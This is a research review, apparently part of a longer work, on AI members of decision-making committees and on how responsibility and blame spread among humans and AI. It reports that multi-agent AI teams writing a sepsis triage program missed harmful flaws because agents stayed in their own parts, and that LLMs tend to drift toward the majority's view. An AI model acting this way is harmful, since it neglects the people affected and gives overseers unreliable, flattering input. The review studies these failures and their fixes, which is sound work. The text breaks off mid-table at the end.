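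The experiment showed that an objecting AI made the discussion more pleasant for the person in the minority. That is useful, but a bank would also want to know whether the AI's objections help catch bad loans. The experiment could not test whether objections improved decisions, because its tasks had no correct answer.

### An AI that speaks for a junior member

The other half of the groups used a more ambitious design, which Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) had described in *Amplifying Minority Voices*. A junior member who is afraid to object sends the AI a private message, which the AI rewrites and posts as its own opinion. When there is no private message, the AI writes its own counterargument, and another part of the system checks that it doesn't repeat a point already made. The other members therefore cannot tell whether an objection came from a colleague or from the AI alone.

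In the experiment, only the junior knew about the private channel. The researchers expected it to make juniors feel safer than counterarguments alone, but it did the reverse. These are the juniors' average ratings on scales from 1 to 7:

| Junior's rating | No AI | AI wrote its own objections | AI also passed on the junior's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt safe to disagree | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Felt marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
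| Satisfied with the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |

The interviews suggest why. Seniors often paid no attention to the AI, and one said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." This hurt nobody when the objection was the AI's own, but when it was the junior's, the junior watched three seniors pass over it and could not say whose it was. One junior had expected the opinion to get more recognition coming from the AI and felt "a little intimidated" when it did not.

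Using the channel was also hard work for juniors, who had to read the case, follow the chat, decide what to tell the AI, and then wait for its next turn while the conversation moved on. They sent about as many messages as without AI. They typed somewhat more, about 709 characters instead of 578, but this increase was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

Only 12 juniors used the private channel, so the size of these effects is uncertain. They were also role-playing among strangers for an afternoon. An employee who could lose a job by objecting may care more about anonymity and less about credit, and Lee and colleagues accept that the channel might still be useful in workplaces where that is a risk.

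On a small expert committee, however, the AI may not be able to keep its source anonymous, because the most useful facts in a hidden profile are those that only one person holds, and these are also the easiest to trace. Only the lender has visited the furniture factory, so if the AI says that the head of production is about to leave, everyone will know who told it. Saying only that "there may be risks in the management team" would protect the lender but leave the committee without the fact it needed.

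### An AI that asks for facts

An AI could also leave objecting to people and focus on getting them to share what they know. Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Bringing Everyone to the Table* with 281 online groups of five people, who chose one of three invented cities to host a sporting event. Each person's facts made the same second-best city look most attractive. Some groups had an LLM facilitator that knew nothing about the cities and was instructed to make sure everyone shared what they knew and to keep track of the pros and cons. Other groups had a human facilitator with the same instructions, received a single reminder to share information, or got no help.

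The LLM was good at getting people to contribute. It addressed individuals by name in about two-thirds of its messages, while the human facilitators, who had no special training, did so in a quarter of theirs. Every member added at least one new fact in 61% of the groups with the LLM and 39% of the groups without help. On average, the LLM's groups brought out about three more of the 30 facts. Some members disliked the attention, and one complained that "it singled me out".

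Groups with an LLM facilitator did not make better decisions. The best city was chosen by 23% of them and by 31% of the groups without help, a difference that could easily be chance. A lack of facts only partly explains the poor choices, because 63% of the groups with an LLM would have chosen the best city if they had simply added up the good and bad points they had mentioned. The groups' choices followed facts about the city everyone had favoured at the start nearly twice as closely as facts about the best city.

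These groups resemble the pilot-selection groups whose members all favoured the same wrong candidate. Nobody had a reason to argue that the new facts should change the decision. The comparison is indirect because the tasks differed, but it suggests that an AI that asks for facts cannot replace a member who disagrees.

How the facts are summed up may matter too. In *Group-level integrative complexity*, Brodbeck, Kugler and colleagues ran a laboratory experiment with four conditions and 12 groups of four students in each. They found that dissent broadened the range of perspectives in a discussion, and that stopping to recap the discussion step by step helped groups bring those perspectives together. The LLM facilitator did summarise, but it posted messages averaging 79 words every 90 seconds during a ten-minute chat, which left members little time to think about them. Alsobay and colleagues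 suggest alternating between collecting facts and reflecting on them.

### An AI that already has the facts

The Mannheim study, which compared informed and partly informed AI members, found a much larger effect on decisions. In *How Can Teams Benefit From AI Team Members?*, Zercher, Jussupow and colleagues (2025) gave 81 student teams the pilot-selection task. Some teams included an AI called Alex, which ran on GPT-3.5, a model now several generations old. When Alex had all the facts about the candidates, 68% of teams chose the best one, compared with 28% of all-human teams, which was close to the 25% expected from guessing among four candidates.

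In other teams, Alex replaced one of the three people and held only the facts that person would have had. Like most of the humans, it therefore started out recommending a wrong candidate. These teams discussed 58% of the facts that only one member held, compared with 39% in all-human teams, but they chose the best candidate only 29% of the time. In all eight teams that did, somebody had favoured that candidate from the start.

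The fully informed Alex helped, but it did not solve the problem that makes hidden profiles hard. The researchers gave it every fact, whereas nobody has told the bank's AI what the lender heard at the factory. The bank's AI could come closer to the informed Alex if every member had to send it their private facts before the meeting, when no colleague is watching. This is reasonable, but none of these experiments tested it.

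### Objections that people leave to the machine

If an AI objects at every meeting, the human members may stop objecting. They can assume that the AI will raise anything important, and the chair can treat its objection as proof that the committee considered the other side. According to the extract in Business Standard, a human advocate who doesn't mean what they say can become "a mere formality", and an AI that objects on schedule seems even easier to treat as one.

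Lee and colleagues found no sign in the short run that juniors left objections to the AI. Juniors sent as many messages when the AI was objecting as when there was no AI. But the groups met with the AI for only 20 minutes, and a habit of leaving objections to it would take months to develop. One junior would happily have used the AI for support, but not as "a main substitute" for speaking.

Members may also discount a good objection because a machine made it. The partly informed Alex had true facts that nobody else on the team had. Teams discussed these facts at length, but they questioned Alex more often and trusted it less than teams with the fully informed version did. Zercher and colleagues think this happened because no human could confirm what Alex told them. If they are right, people are most suspicious of an AI's objection when it contains something new, which is when the committee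 needs it most. An AI should meet less suspicion if it can cite its source, such as a page in the accounts or an article in the trade press.

An AI's skill at arguing is of little use in a committee that doesn't have to answer it. When the AI beat champion debaters, the participants were talking to it alone and had to read its replies. The seniors in the Korean experiment, however, were talking to each other, already agreed, and could carry on as if the AI had posted nothing.

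The AI may join the majority instead. In the second version of the loan case it recommends approval, so colleagues can tell a lender with doubts that "even the AI agrees", although it has only read the same file they have. Zercher and colleagues' results are mildly reassuring, since Alex's support for a wrong favourite seemed to influence teams less than their inability to check its facts did. But the AI's agreement with a colleague swayed one of the outvoted teachers in the essay experiment. The added pressure on a dissenter probably depends on how much the members already trust the AI.

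### Whether an objector has to mean it

Sincerity matters partly because a sincere objection is evidence in itself. Suppose 20 of every 100 loans that a committee is inclined to approve are bad. A good specialist objects to 12 of the 20 bad loans and to 8 of the 80 sound ones. Once the specialist objects, the chance that a loan is bad rises from 20% to 60%, before anyone has heard the reasons. A devil's advocate objects to all 100, so the chance stays at 20% and the committee has only the advocate's arguments to judge.

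An AI can be in either position, and we can tell which without settling whether it has beliefs. If the bank tells it to argue against every loan, it is a devil's advocate. If it assesses each loan and objects only to some, its objections are informative in the same way as the specialist's, as long as they depend on the loan.

An AI cannot serve as a dissenter if it gives way whenever the other members agree. LLMs tend to agree with their users, so a model that has read the chair's opinion may soften its own. Seniors in Lee and colleagues' experiment noticed that the AI sometimes shifted its position to match the group's consensus, and they found it less credible as a result. The design may have encouraged this, because it required the AI to acknowledge the majority's view before questioning it.

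The other difficulty is that whoever writes the AI's instructions can influence what it objects to. A head of lending whose bonus depends on volume could tell it to look for gaps in the paperwork and leave the bank's exposure to furniture makers to others. The committee would then hear an objection at every meeting, but not the more important one about exposure. A human advocate given a similarly slanted brief may know about the exposure anyway and mention it. Members also may not find out what the AI has been told to do. The seniors in the Korean groups did not know that the AI was passing on a junior's views, and Zercher and colleagues did not tell their teams how much Alex knew.

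Even so, an objection can be useful whoever makes it and for whatever reason. If the AI points out that one customer buys 40% of the furniture maker's output, the committee can confirm this in the accounts and act on it without asking whether the AI was sincere. A mistaken objection can also help if answering it brings out other facts.

This reply works best for objections that members can check before they vote, and less well for objections meant to make people reconsider something they already believe. Nemeth's participants read identical arguments but responded differently when they knew that the speaker had been playing a part. The same might not happen with an AI, since her advocates were people and no experiment described here compares an AI told to object with one that reached its objection by assessing the case. But the results with AI so far are consistent with hers. Counterarguments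 that an AI wrote on instruction made juniors more comfortable, though the seniors mostly still prevailed, and the AI that clearly improved decisions did so by supplying facts that the other members lacked.

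## Whether members feel and act less responsible

Members who rely on a colleague or an AI to object may also rely on them to check the facts. On the furniture loan, any of the five members could call the firm's big customer to ask about next year's orders, but each may assume that someone else has already called or that the AI would have flagged a problem. Since the 1960s, psychologists have studied how people wait for others to act, first in emergencies.

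### Waiting for somebody else

Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, put New York students alone in small rooms to discuss college life over an intercom. One speaker then seemed to have a seizure, begged for help, choked and went silent. The participant could not talk to the other listeners or find out what they were doing. All the other voices were recordings, and Darley and Latané varied how many other people the participant believed were listening.

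| Who could hear the seizure, as the participant believed | Reported it before the voice was cut off | Average time to respond | Chance that at least one of them reports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The participant alone | 85% | 52 seconds | 85% |
| The participant and one other | 62% | 93 seconds | 86% |
| The participant and four others | 31% | 166 seconds | 84% |

The last column is calculated from the second. If each of *n* listeners reports the seizure with probability *p*, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By this calculation, five listeners were no more likely than one to get help before the voice was cut off. They were also slower. After 45 seconds, about half of the lone listeners had gone for help, but nobody in the largest groups had. The samples were small, with 13 participants each in the first and last rows.

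Those who did nothing were still concerned about the victim. Many had trembling hands and asked the experimenter whether the victim was all right. Darley and Latané suggest that people find it easier to wait when others are listening, because the others share the duty to help and the blame for not helping, and because one of them may already have acted. The last reason applies only when people can't see what the others are doing. Committee members who read a file alone before the meeting are in a similar position, and they usually know even less about what the AI has checked than about what their colleagues have checked.

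Participants in the larger groups said they had been aware of the others but that this hadn't affected their behaviour. A bank therefore can't learn much by asking members whether the AI has made them less careful. It would do better to compare how many calls members make and how many errors they find in the file with and without the AI.

A bystander in an emergency can get the victim help by acting alone, but a committee member can check everything, vote against a bad loan and still see it approved. Members who expect to be outvoted have a further reason not to bother, because they can tell themselves the result would have been the same anyway.

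### How much one vote contributes

In *Responsibility and Blame*, the computer scientists Chockler and Halpern propose a measure of how much a single vote contributes to a result. A voter on the winning side has a degree of responsibility of 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other votes that would have to change to make that voter's vote pivotal. If a candidate wins 6–5, each of the six winning votes is pivotal, so *k* is 0 and each voter scores 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five others would have to switch, so each voter scores 1/6. People who voted for the loser score 0.

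Suppose the chair, the lender and the analyst approve the furniture loan, while the risk manager and the trade specialist vote against it. The loan passes 3–2, and each of the three who approved scores 1. Now suppose the AI takes the trade specialist's seat and votes for approval. The loan passes 4–1, and one other vote would have to change before any approving vote became pivotal, so each approving voter scores 1/2. The chair, the lender and the analyst voted the same way in both cases, but their degree of responsibility is half what it was.

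The AI has not taken over the half that each of them lost. The scores add up to 3 in the first case and 2 in the second, so they are not shares of a fixed total. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) makes the related point that the degree of responsibility does not behave like a probability, even though it lies between 0 and 1.

The scores also depend on whether the AI votes or only advises. If it only advises, the same human votes produce a 3–1 approval, and the chair would break a tie. The lender and the analyst again score 1/2, but the chair scores 1, because the chair could switch sides to create a 2–2 tie and then break it against the loan. The chair is therefore the only person whose vote alone could change the outcome, and giving the AI a vote takes that power away.

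These calculations treat the votes as independent. If all four people copy the AI, its recommendation scores 1, because changing it would change every vote and so the result. Each person scores less than 1, because the loan would still pass if only that person switched. The minutes would show five equal votes for approval, so a reader could not tell that the decision had depended on the AI's.

Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, reports that the measure roughly matches how people allocate responsibility. By design, the measure leaves out intentions and the alternatives a person had, both of which Chockler and Halpern consider necessary for moral judgement. A lender who hid the news about the head of production gets the same score as an analyst who checked every figure, if both voted for the loan.

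The score also doesn't depend on what a voter knew. Chockler and Halpern define a separate *degree of blame*, which is the degree of responsibility a person could expect to have, given what they knew before acting. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, but only one rifle has a live bullet, and nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10. No formula of this kind settles whether anyone on a committee *deserves* blame.

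### Choices that may not matter

Members vote before they know the count, so what they do depends on how likely they think their vote is to be pivotal. Suppose the analyst thinks each of the other four members is 75% likely to approve a loan, independently of one another. The analyst's vote is pivotal if exactly two of them approve, which happens 21% of the time. If one of the four is an AI that has already recommended approval, exactly one of the remaining three must approve, and the chance falls to 14%. If the recommendation also makes each of those three 90% likely to approve, the chance falls to less than 3%.

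Falk, Neuber and Szech (2020), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, tested whether people behave worse when they are less likely to be pivotal. Some of their 252 participants decided alone between receiving €10, in which case a healthy mouse would die, and receiving nothing, in which case it would live. Others made the choice in groups of eight with eight mice, without knowing what the rest of the group was choosing. Each person who chose the money received €10, but a single such choice was enough to kill all eight mice. (The mice were unwanted laboratory animals that would otherwise all have been killed.)

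Of the people deciding alone, 46.0% took the money, compared with 58.6% of those in groups. The difference in individual choices was modest, but every group contained at least one person who took the money, so all the mice in the group condition died.

A second experiment replaced the mice with a €15 donation to a charity for children with cancer. Among people deciding alone, 39.7% kept €10 for themselves instead of donating. In groups of eight, where one selfish choice cancelled the whole group's donation of €120, 58.3% kept the money. After learning what had happened to their group's donation, participants unexpectedly had to choose again. The selfish share rose by 12.5 percentage points in groups but hardly changed among people deciding alone. This is worrying for committees, which meet repeatedly and learn how their votes turn out.

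The participants' expectations fit the explanation. Those who thought they were less likely to be pivotal were more likely to take the money. Falk and colleagues also asked 87 uninvolved people to estimate the chances of being pivotal in the charity experiment. Their estimates were similar on average, which suggests that participants had not simply adopted their belief afterwards as an excuse. Participants greatly overestimated how likely they were to be pivotal. About 18% of those certain that their choice would make no difference still refused the money.

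In Falk and colleagues' model, a person who cares only about consequences does the right thing if the harm, multiplied by the chance of preventing it, outweighs the personal burden of acting. Suppose objecting would lead to an unpleasant argument between the analyst and the chair. At a 21% chance of being pivotal, objecting is worthwhile if the bad loan would trouble the analyst about five times as much as the argument. At a 2.7% chance, it would have to trouble the analyst 37 times as much. This counts only the effect of the vote, and an analyst who could also persuade others would have more reason to object.

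The members of these laboratory groups never spoke, and one selfish choice settled the result, whereas a credit committee's result is settled only after three members have approved. When Falk and colleagues had people choose one after another and see the earlier choices, nearly everyone took the money once somebody else had cancelled the donation. In the first round, the first person to choose in each group was about as generous as people deciding alone, but in the second round they were much less so. The last members to vote on a loan that already has a majority may be similarly tempted to go along, although they would not receive €10 for doing so.

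### Blame for the deciding vote

A member may also want to avoid casting the deciding vote. Bartling, Fischbacher and Schudy examined this with 144 students in Zurich in *Pivotality and responsibility attribution in sequential voting* (2015). In each group of six, three people voted publicly, one after another, on how to divide 30 points. They could give everyone 5 points, or give 9 to each voter and 1 to each of the three people without a vote. Afterwards, one of those three could pay 1 point to take up to 7 points from the voters.

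When the unequal split won, the punishment depended on what each voter had done:

| The voter's part in the unequal result | Average points taken away |
|---|---|
| Cast the pivotal vote for it | 2.12 |
| Voted for it while the result was open, but was not pivotal | 1.72 |
| Voted for it after the result was settled | 0.86 |
| Voted against it | 0.15 |

The pivotal voter was punished most, but only slightly more than another voter who had helped bring about the unequal split. Bartling and colleagues found that intention explained about twice as much of the variation in punishment as being pivotal did. *An Experimental Study on Responsibility Attribution in Sequential Decision-Making*, from Helmut Schmidt University in Hamburg, could not replicate the extra punishment for the pivotal voter and found that the unkindness of the choice determined punishment. On this evidence, people affected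 by a decision mainly blame members for what they tried to do, and any extra blame for casting the deciding vote is small and uncertain.

Some voters nevertheless tried to avoid casting the deciding vote. Of the 43 who always chose the unequal split when they had the deciding third vote, nine voted against it when they voted second and the first voter had supported it. They were probably hoping that the third voter would approve it and take the blame. Second voters in that position averaged 7.75 points if they voted for the equal split and 7.10 if they voted for the unequal one.

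An AI voter could make it safer to vote against a loan just for the record. If the risk manager knows that the AI approves almost every loan of this type, they can vote no and still expect the loan to pass. The AI has no points or bonus to lose. The minutes would then show a dissenting vote from someone who wanted the loan approved and didn't intend to persuade anyone.

People may also choose to decide in a group because it protects them. El Zein and Bahrami (2020) ran two experiments on how losses and regret affect people's choice between deciding alone and joining a group. They concluded, in the words of their title, that "joining a group diverts regret and responsibility away from the individual". Members can get this protection even if the group decides no better than they would alone, so they may welcome an AI member for reasons that have little to do with its accuracy, especially when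 any decision could turn out badly.

### When the partner is a machine

All these partners were human, or participants believed they were. People might feel more responsible when they share a decision with a machine than with another person, since a machine cannot feel guilty or be punished. *Sharing responsibility with a machine* (Kirchkamp and Strobel, 2019) tested this with 399 participants in Jena, Germany. Some decided alone whether to split money equally with a recipient or take slightly more and leave the recipient much less. Others shared the choice with another person or with a computer, and the unequal split took effect only if both partners chose it. Participants knew that the computer chose each option as often as people had in earlier sessions.

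People who shared the choice with another person rated their responsibility for the outcome 14 points lower, on a scale from 0 to 100, than people who decided alone. People paired with a computer rated theirs 2 points lower than people paired with a human, which was not a significant difference (95% confidence interval from 9 points lower to 4 points higher). Responsibility for the recipient's payoff did not differ significantly either. The computer chose in place of a second person, who had no say but still received money. Participants felt 19 points more responsible for that person's payoff than for the payoff of a human partner who made a choice.

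Participants' ratings of guilt did not differ significantly between the three conditions. People deciding alone made selfish choices least often, followed by people with a computer partner and then people with a human partner. These differences were not significant either, so there was no clear evidence that feeling less responsible made people behave more selfishly.

One possible reason is that each participant had a veto. Anyone who wanted an equal split could guarantee it, so nobody could say that the recipient would have lost out anyway. Voters under majority rule can often say that. But a veto does not always prevent selfishness. Kirchkamp and Strobel cite a smaller experiment with the same rule and only human partners, in which 65% of participants chose selfishly when sharing the decision and 26% did when deciding alone.

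Another reason for caution is that the abstract of an earlier conference version, Strobel and Kirchkamp (2017), reported a "strong treatment effect on perceived responsibility" when comparing machine and human partners, but the abstract of the final version reports none. The computer was also very simple. It had read no file, gave no reasons and had no reputation for being right, so participants had little reason to trust its judgement over their own. An LLM that has processed every loan the bank ever made might relieve members of more responsibility, but this experiment could not show whether it would.

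Some people will spend extra time to involve an AI in an uncomfortable decision. In *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, participants divided $10 between themselves and a recipient and could involve ChatGPT in the choice, although this made the experiment much longer. About 35% did so, and they gave away significantly less than the others. But participants chose whether to involve ChatGPT, so those who did may have been stingier to begin with.

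Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023), in *Intelligence brings responsibility*, found that onlookers saw even basic AI assistants as sharing responsibility with their users, while still regarding them strongly as tools. Active assistants received more credit than blame. If the same holds for committees, an AI member may get more credit for a good loan than blame for a bad one, so members who hope it will take the blame may be disappointed.

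### Diffusion among AI agents

The AI in the fifth seat may itself be a team of *agents*, AIs that carry out tasks with some independence. One might check the accounts while another searches the trade press and a third writes the recommendation. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) found that responsibility can diffuse in such teams too. The study looked only at behaviour, so the result does not depend on whether an AI can feel responsible.

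Srinivasan and colleagues compared a single AI agent with a team of nine, in which a project manager divided the work among eight programmers. All the agents in a team ran on the same model, one of five from the American company Anthropic. In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. It was impossible to do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

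The teams' programs usually missed more patients with sepsis than the single agents' programs did. The gap in the share of cases caught was about 59 percentage points with Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, about 35 points with two other models, and 5 points or less with the two least capable. But when the task was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models' gaps were between 12 and 17.

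To find out why, the researchers had another AI read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the finished program on real data, noticed that it would harm patients, and tried to fix it. Agents in teams did these things less often. They tended to stay within their assigned part of the work, even when they saw a problem that a single agent would have fixed. This can leave nobody looking after the whole program, though it is sensible behavior for a programmer told to write one part.

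On average across the models, single agents caught 24 percentage points more of the sepsis cases than teams did. The difference fell to 4 points once Srinivasan and colleagues adjusted for the three behaviours, so the behaviours statistically account for 84% of the gap. That figure may be somewhat too high, because the AI that read the transcripts knew how each program had performed and might have looked harder for failures in the bad runs, although it had to quote evidence for each failure it recorded. On the news task, the behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models.

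The attempts to close the gap on the sepsis task may be the part of the study most useful to human committees. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. A group chat helped somewhat with the more capable models. Telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system did not close the gap either.

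Making one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole system, with permission to change any part of it, worked much better. Teams with such a safety lead caught 26 percentage points more cases than ordinary teams, though the benefit varied between models. The most reliable arrangement combined a safety lead with a document in which the project manager set out, before the work began, what the system had to do to be safe. Teams with both caught 32 percentage points more cases than ordinary teams. The document seems to have worked differently from the lead, since it made agents more cautious in their own parts of the work without making them test the whole program more often.

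A similar arrangement helped when agents wrote consulting proposals, sometimes for ethically dubious clients. With the model that showed the clearest gap, a team with an independent ethics lead outside the normal chain of command scored higher on ethics than a single agent. All the models came from one company, and a human committee might respond differently to naming one responsible person. Still, if the bank's AI member is a team, the bank can ask which agent has to check the whole recommendation and whether it has the authority to change it.

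## Who can fairly be blamed for a committee's error

If a bank names one person to check a recommendation, everyone knows whom to question when the recommendation turns out to be wrong. But that person can't fairly be blamed for everything the other members did. Suppose the committee approves the furniture loan and the firm collapses a year later. The lender had said nothing about the head of production, the analyst had not called the big customer, the chair had rushed the meeting, and the AI had recommended approval. All of this contributed to the loss, but no member could have made the loan alone.

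### Many hands

Governments had this problem long before AI. So many officials contribute to a decision, in so many ways, that it is difficult to hold any of them responsible. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called this the *problem of many hands*. The usual answers are to blame whoever is in charge or the organisation as a whole. Thompson thought both answers distort the idea of responsibility, and preferred to ask what each person caused and whether they acted knowingly and freely.

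*Voids or Fragmentation*, by Braham and van Hees, turns this approach into three conditions. People are responsible for an outcome if they can plan and tell right from wrong, their conduct helped to cause it, and they had a reasonable alternative that would have made them less likely to cause it. A vote counts as a cause if it was a necessary part of some set of votes that was enough for the result. When the credit committee approves a loan 4–1, three votes for approval would have been enough, but two would not. Each of the four votes is therefore a necessary part of some set of three, so all four helped to cause the approval. "It would have passed without me" is no excuse on this test, although a bigger majority lowers each voter's score on Chockler and Halpern's measure.

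If nobody meets all three conditions, there is a *responsibility void*. Responsibility can also be *fragmented*, with members responsible for different features of the result. In Braham and van Hees's example, a hiring committee splits evenly between Ben and Alice, who are social choice theorists (they study collective decisions), and Charlie, who is an econometrician. The chair breaks the tie for Ben. The member who voted for Alice is partly responsible for the choice of a social choice theorist, because a vote for Charlie would have made that less likely. That member is not responsible for the choice of a man. The member who voted for Charlie is partly responsible for the choice of a man, but not for the choice of a social choice theorist.

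Braham and van Hees prove that, with three or more possible outcomes, only a dictator's decisions can be free of two problems: sometimes nobody is responsible, and sometimes members are responsible for different things. A committee that always wants somebody to be responsible must therefore accept that the second problem will sometimes occur.

They also think that voids are rare on committees, and they consider one kind, in which every member has the same false but justified belief, too peculiar to worry about. An AI member could make it less peculiar, because it can give everyone the same mistaken belief at once. A careless analyst who misleads the other members is to blame, but if an AI with a good record misleads them and nobody had a reason to check, there may be no careless person to blame.

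### A decision that nobody can explain

A committee can also reach a decision that doesn't follow from its members' joint views. The philosopher Philip Pettit calls this the *discursive dilemma*. For example, a tumour board might consist of a surgeon, an anaesthetist and an AI with a vote. All three accept that the board should recommend an operation only if the tumour is operable and the patient is fit for surgery.

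| Member | Is the tumour operable? | Is the patient fit? | Should the board recommend operating? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anaesthetist | Yes | No | No |
| AI | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **No** |

The board's decision conflicts with its majority findings, even though each member's views are consistent. If the patient asks why there will be no operation, the board can't cite the tumour or the patient's health, because majorities found both acceptable. The anaesthetist can explain one of the two deciding votes against operating, though with a reason that the rest of the board rejected. The AI cast the other vote. An LLM can produce an explanation of its vote and answer questions about it, but both doctors believe that the explanation is wrong, so no person on the board can sincerely defend the judgement behind that vote.

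The board could instead vote on the two questions and let the answers determine its recommendation. It would then recommend operating, and the surgeon could give a complete and honest explanation. But the board would find the patient fit only because the surgeon and the AI outvoted the anaesthetist, who probably knows most about that question. *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List, 2021) cites formal results showing that replacing majority voting with a similar rule for each question doesn't generally solve the problem.

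The dilemma is worse if the board also votes on a third question, whether surgery would help more than radiotherapy, and only the surgeon answers no. Each question then gets a 2–1 yes, so a board that goes question by question would recommend the operation even though all three members oppose it. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, discuss Pettit's claim that such cases create a "problem of no hands", in which the group is responsible but no member is.

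*Voids or Fragmentation* replies that members could have voted strategically. The surgeon, for example, could have stopped the operation by voting that the tumour was inoperable. This reply is weak for a tumour board, because a false finding in the patient's file could mislead the next doctor. A better reply is that the members can see where their answers lead and reopen the discussion. If the rules forbid that, whoever wrote them bears some of the blame.

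### Whether the machine leaves a gap

We normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible for what it does. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that this is unfair when the machine learns, because they can no longer predict its behaviour. He concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept a *responsibility gap*.

List thinks such gaps are possible but denies that unpredictability alone excuses anyone. This seems right for a bank. The bank can't know which loans its AI will misjudge, but it knows the AI will misjudge some, and it can decide how much to rely on it.

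List compares AI systems with organisations. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company, but nobody's legal responsibility seemed to match the harm. One solution is to hold the company itself responsible. List argues that an AI could in principle be responsible too, if it can make and act on moral judgements, has the relevant information and controls its choices. Until AI systems meet these conditions, in List's view, regulators should allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if a legal representative takes over the responsibility. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a comment on List, objects that requiring "moral" AI is too onerous, and that transferring responsibility in this way works only where there is already an independent case for holding the group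 responsible.

Other philosophers deny that there is a gap. Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* that the real difficulty is that so many people are responsible. On this view, people must answer for a harm if they caused it and had a duty to guard against it, even if they did nothing wrong. Those who develop, test, approve and use an AI may all meet this condition. On the credit committee, the members who approved the loan, the managers who gave the AI a seat, and the staff who configured it could all meet it. Wood (2024) argues similarly in *Reply to Collective Responsibility and Artificial Intelligence* that some human is almost always plainly responsible for deploying an autonomous weapon.

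Kiener uses "responsibility" to mean a duty to explain oneself, whereas Matthias also has blame and legal liability in mind. Even if a hundred people each owe an explanation, it does not follow that any of them deserves punishment.

The committee itself might be to blame instead. Storrs-Fox argues in *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible* that a group of people and AIs can be culpable for an action, but only if its human members play an appropriate part in bringing it about. The humans supply the grasp of right and wrong that the AI lacks. Four people who discuss a loan with an AI could meet this condition, but they probably don't if they just sign a list of its approvals once a week. The philosopher Isaac Taylor is more sceptical. He argues that collective responsibility either doesn't apply to the use of AI or doesn't remove the problems of having nobody responsible. For example,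 the bank can pay compensation, but blaming the bank doesn't settle whether the lender was wrong to keep quiet.

A single AI voter leaves a smaller responsibility gap than the machines Matthias described. On a committee of five, a majority that includes the AI also includes at least two people, whose votes helped cause the result. Whether they deserve blame depends on whether they had a reasonable alternative, such as checking a doubtful figure. A gap is most plausible when the AI's makers had been careful and those people had no reason to doubt the AI.

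### When the nearest person takes the blame

The opposite danger is that somebody gets too much blame. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled. That person protects the technology and its makers, as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, quotes Karen Yeung's 2019 warning that human supervisors could become "largely totemic humans whose central role becomes soaking up fault".

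A member who followed the AI fits this description only if they had little real control. Suppose the chair gives an analyst four minutes for each loan, the AI doesn't show its sources, and the bank demands a written defence of every override but not of any approval. If the analyst then approves a bad loan, the people who set those conditions deserve much of the blame. But an analyst who had two days, the accounts and the customer's telephone number had control and didn't use it.

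A member who overrode the AI clearly had some control, at least if their vote mattered, but hindsight can make blaming them unfair. Suppose a committee overrides the AI in 20 cases and is right in 12 of them. It makes eight mistakes, whereas following the AI would have led to 12. But the file on each of the eight contains a correct recommendation that the committee rejected, while members who had followed the AI could have pointed to its advice in all 12. If auditors look only at the mistakes, they will discourage overrides that made the committee more accurate.

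Judging both members by what they knew at the time would be fairer. A lender who knows that a firm's head of production is leaving has a good reason to override a recommendation to approve its loan, even if the firm would have repaid it. Dislike of the borrower would not become a good reason if the firm later failed.

People don't necessarily hold a technology more responsible when it leaves a person with less control. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which 274 participants supervised a simulated drone through ten critical situations. An AI let some of them choose from six actions and limited others to four, two or one. The number of options did not change how responsible participants rated the AI and its developer.

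### How observers divide the blame

The blame that committee members actually receive may differ from what is fair. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with about 1,800 people, on who gets blamed for bad lending. Participants read about a two-member bank team that had made a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants. They then divided responsibility, on a scale from 0 to 100, between a human employee and a teammate, who was either another person or an AI.

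The employee's share was 7 to 14 points higher when the teammate was an AI than when it was a person. For example, when a team had put the wrong file numbers on loan applications, participants gave the employee 65 points if the teammate was an AI and 54 if it was a person. The shift also appeared when participants imagined being the employee. Participants saw the AI as less free to act on its own, and this perception statistically accounted for about 44% of the difference in the experiment that tested it as an explanation.

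These results suggest that an AI is a poor scapegoat. However, rating the AI as less to blame automatically meant rating the human as more to blame, so the results couldn't show whether the AI changed the total amount of blame. The teams also had only two members, and the mistakes were hypothetical. Kirchkamp and Strobel found no significant shift of this kind when people made real choices about money.

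Blame also depends on who carries out the harmful act. In some of the scenarios in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), one party asked another to make money, and the second chose to hack banks to do it. Participants put more blame on whichever party did the hacking, human or AI. On most committees people carry out the decision, so this tendency would increase their share of the blame.

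Following advice reduces punishment only somewhat. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), Leib, Köbis and Soraperra had some people choose between keeping 100 points and keeping 60 while giving 40 to a climate charity. Another 633 people could then spend up to 20 of their own points punishing each choice, and each point spent took three from the person punished.

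| Advice before a selfish choice | Average points spent on punishment |
|---|---|
| Advised to be selfish | 4.3 |
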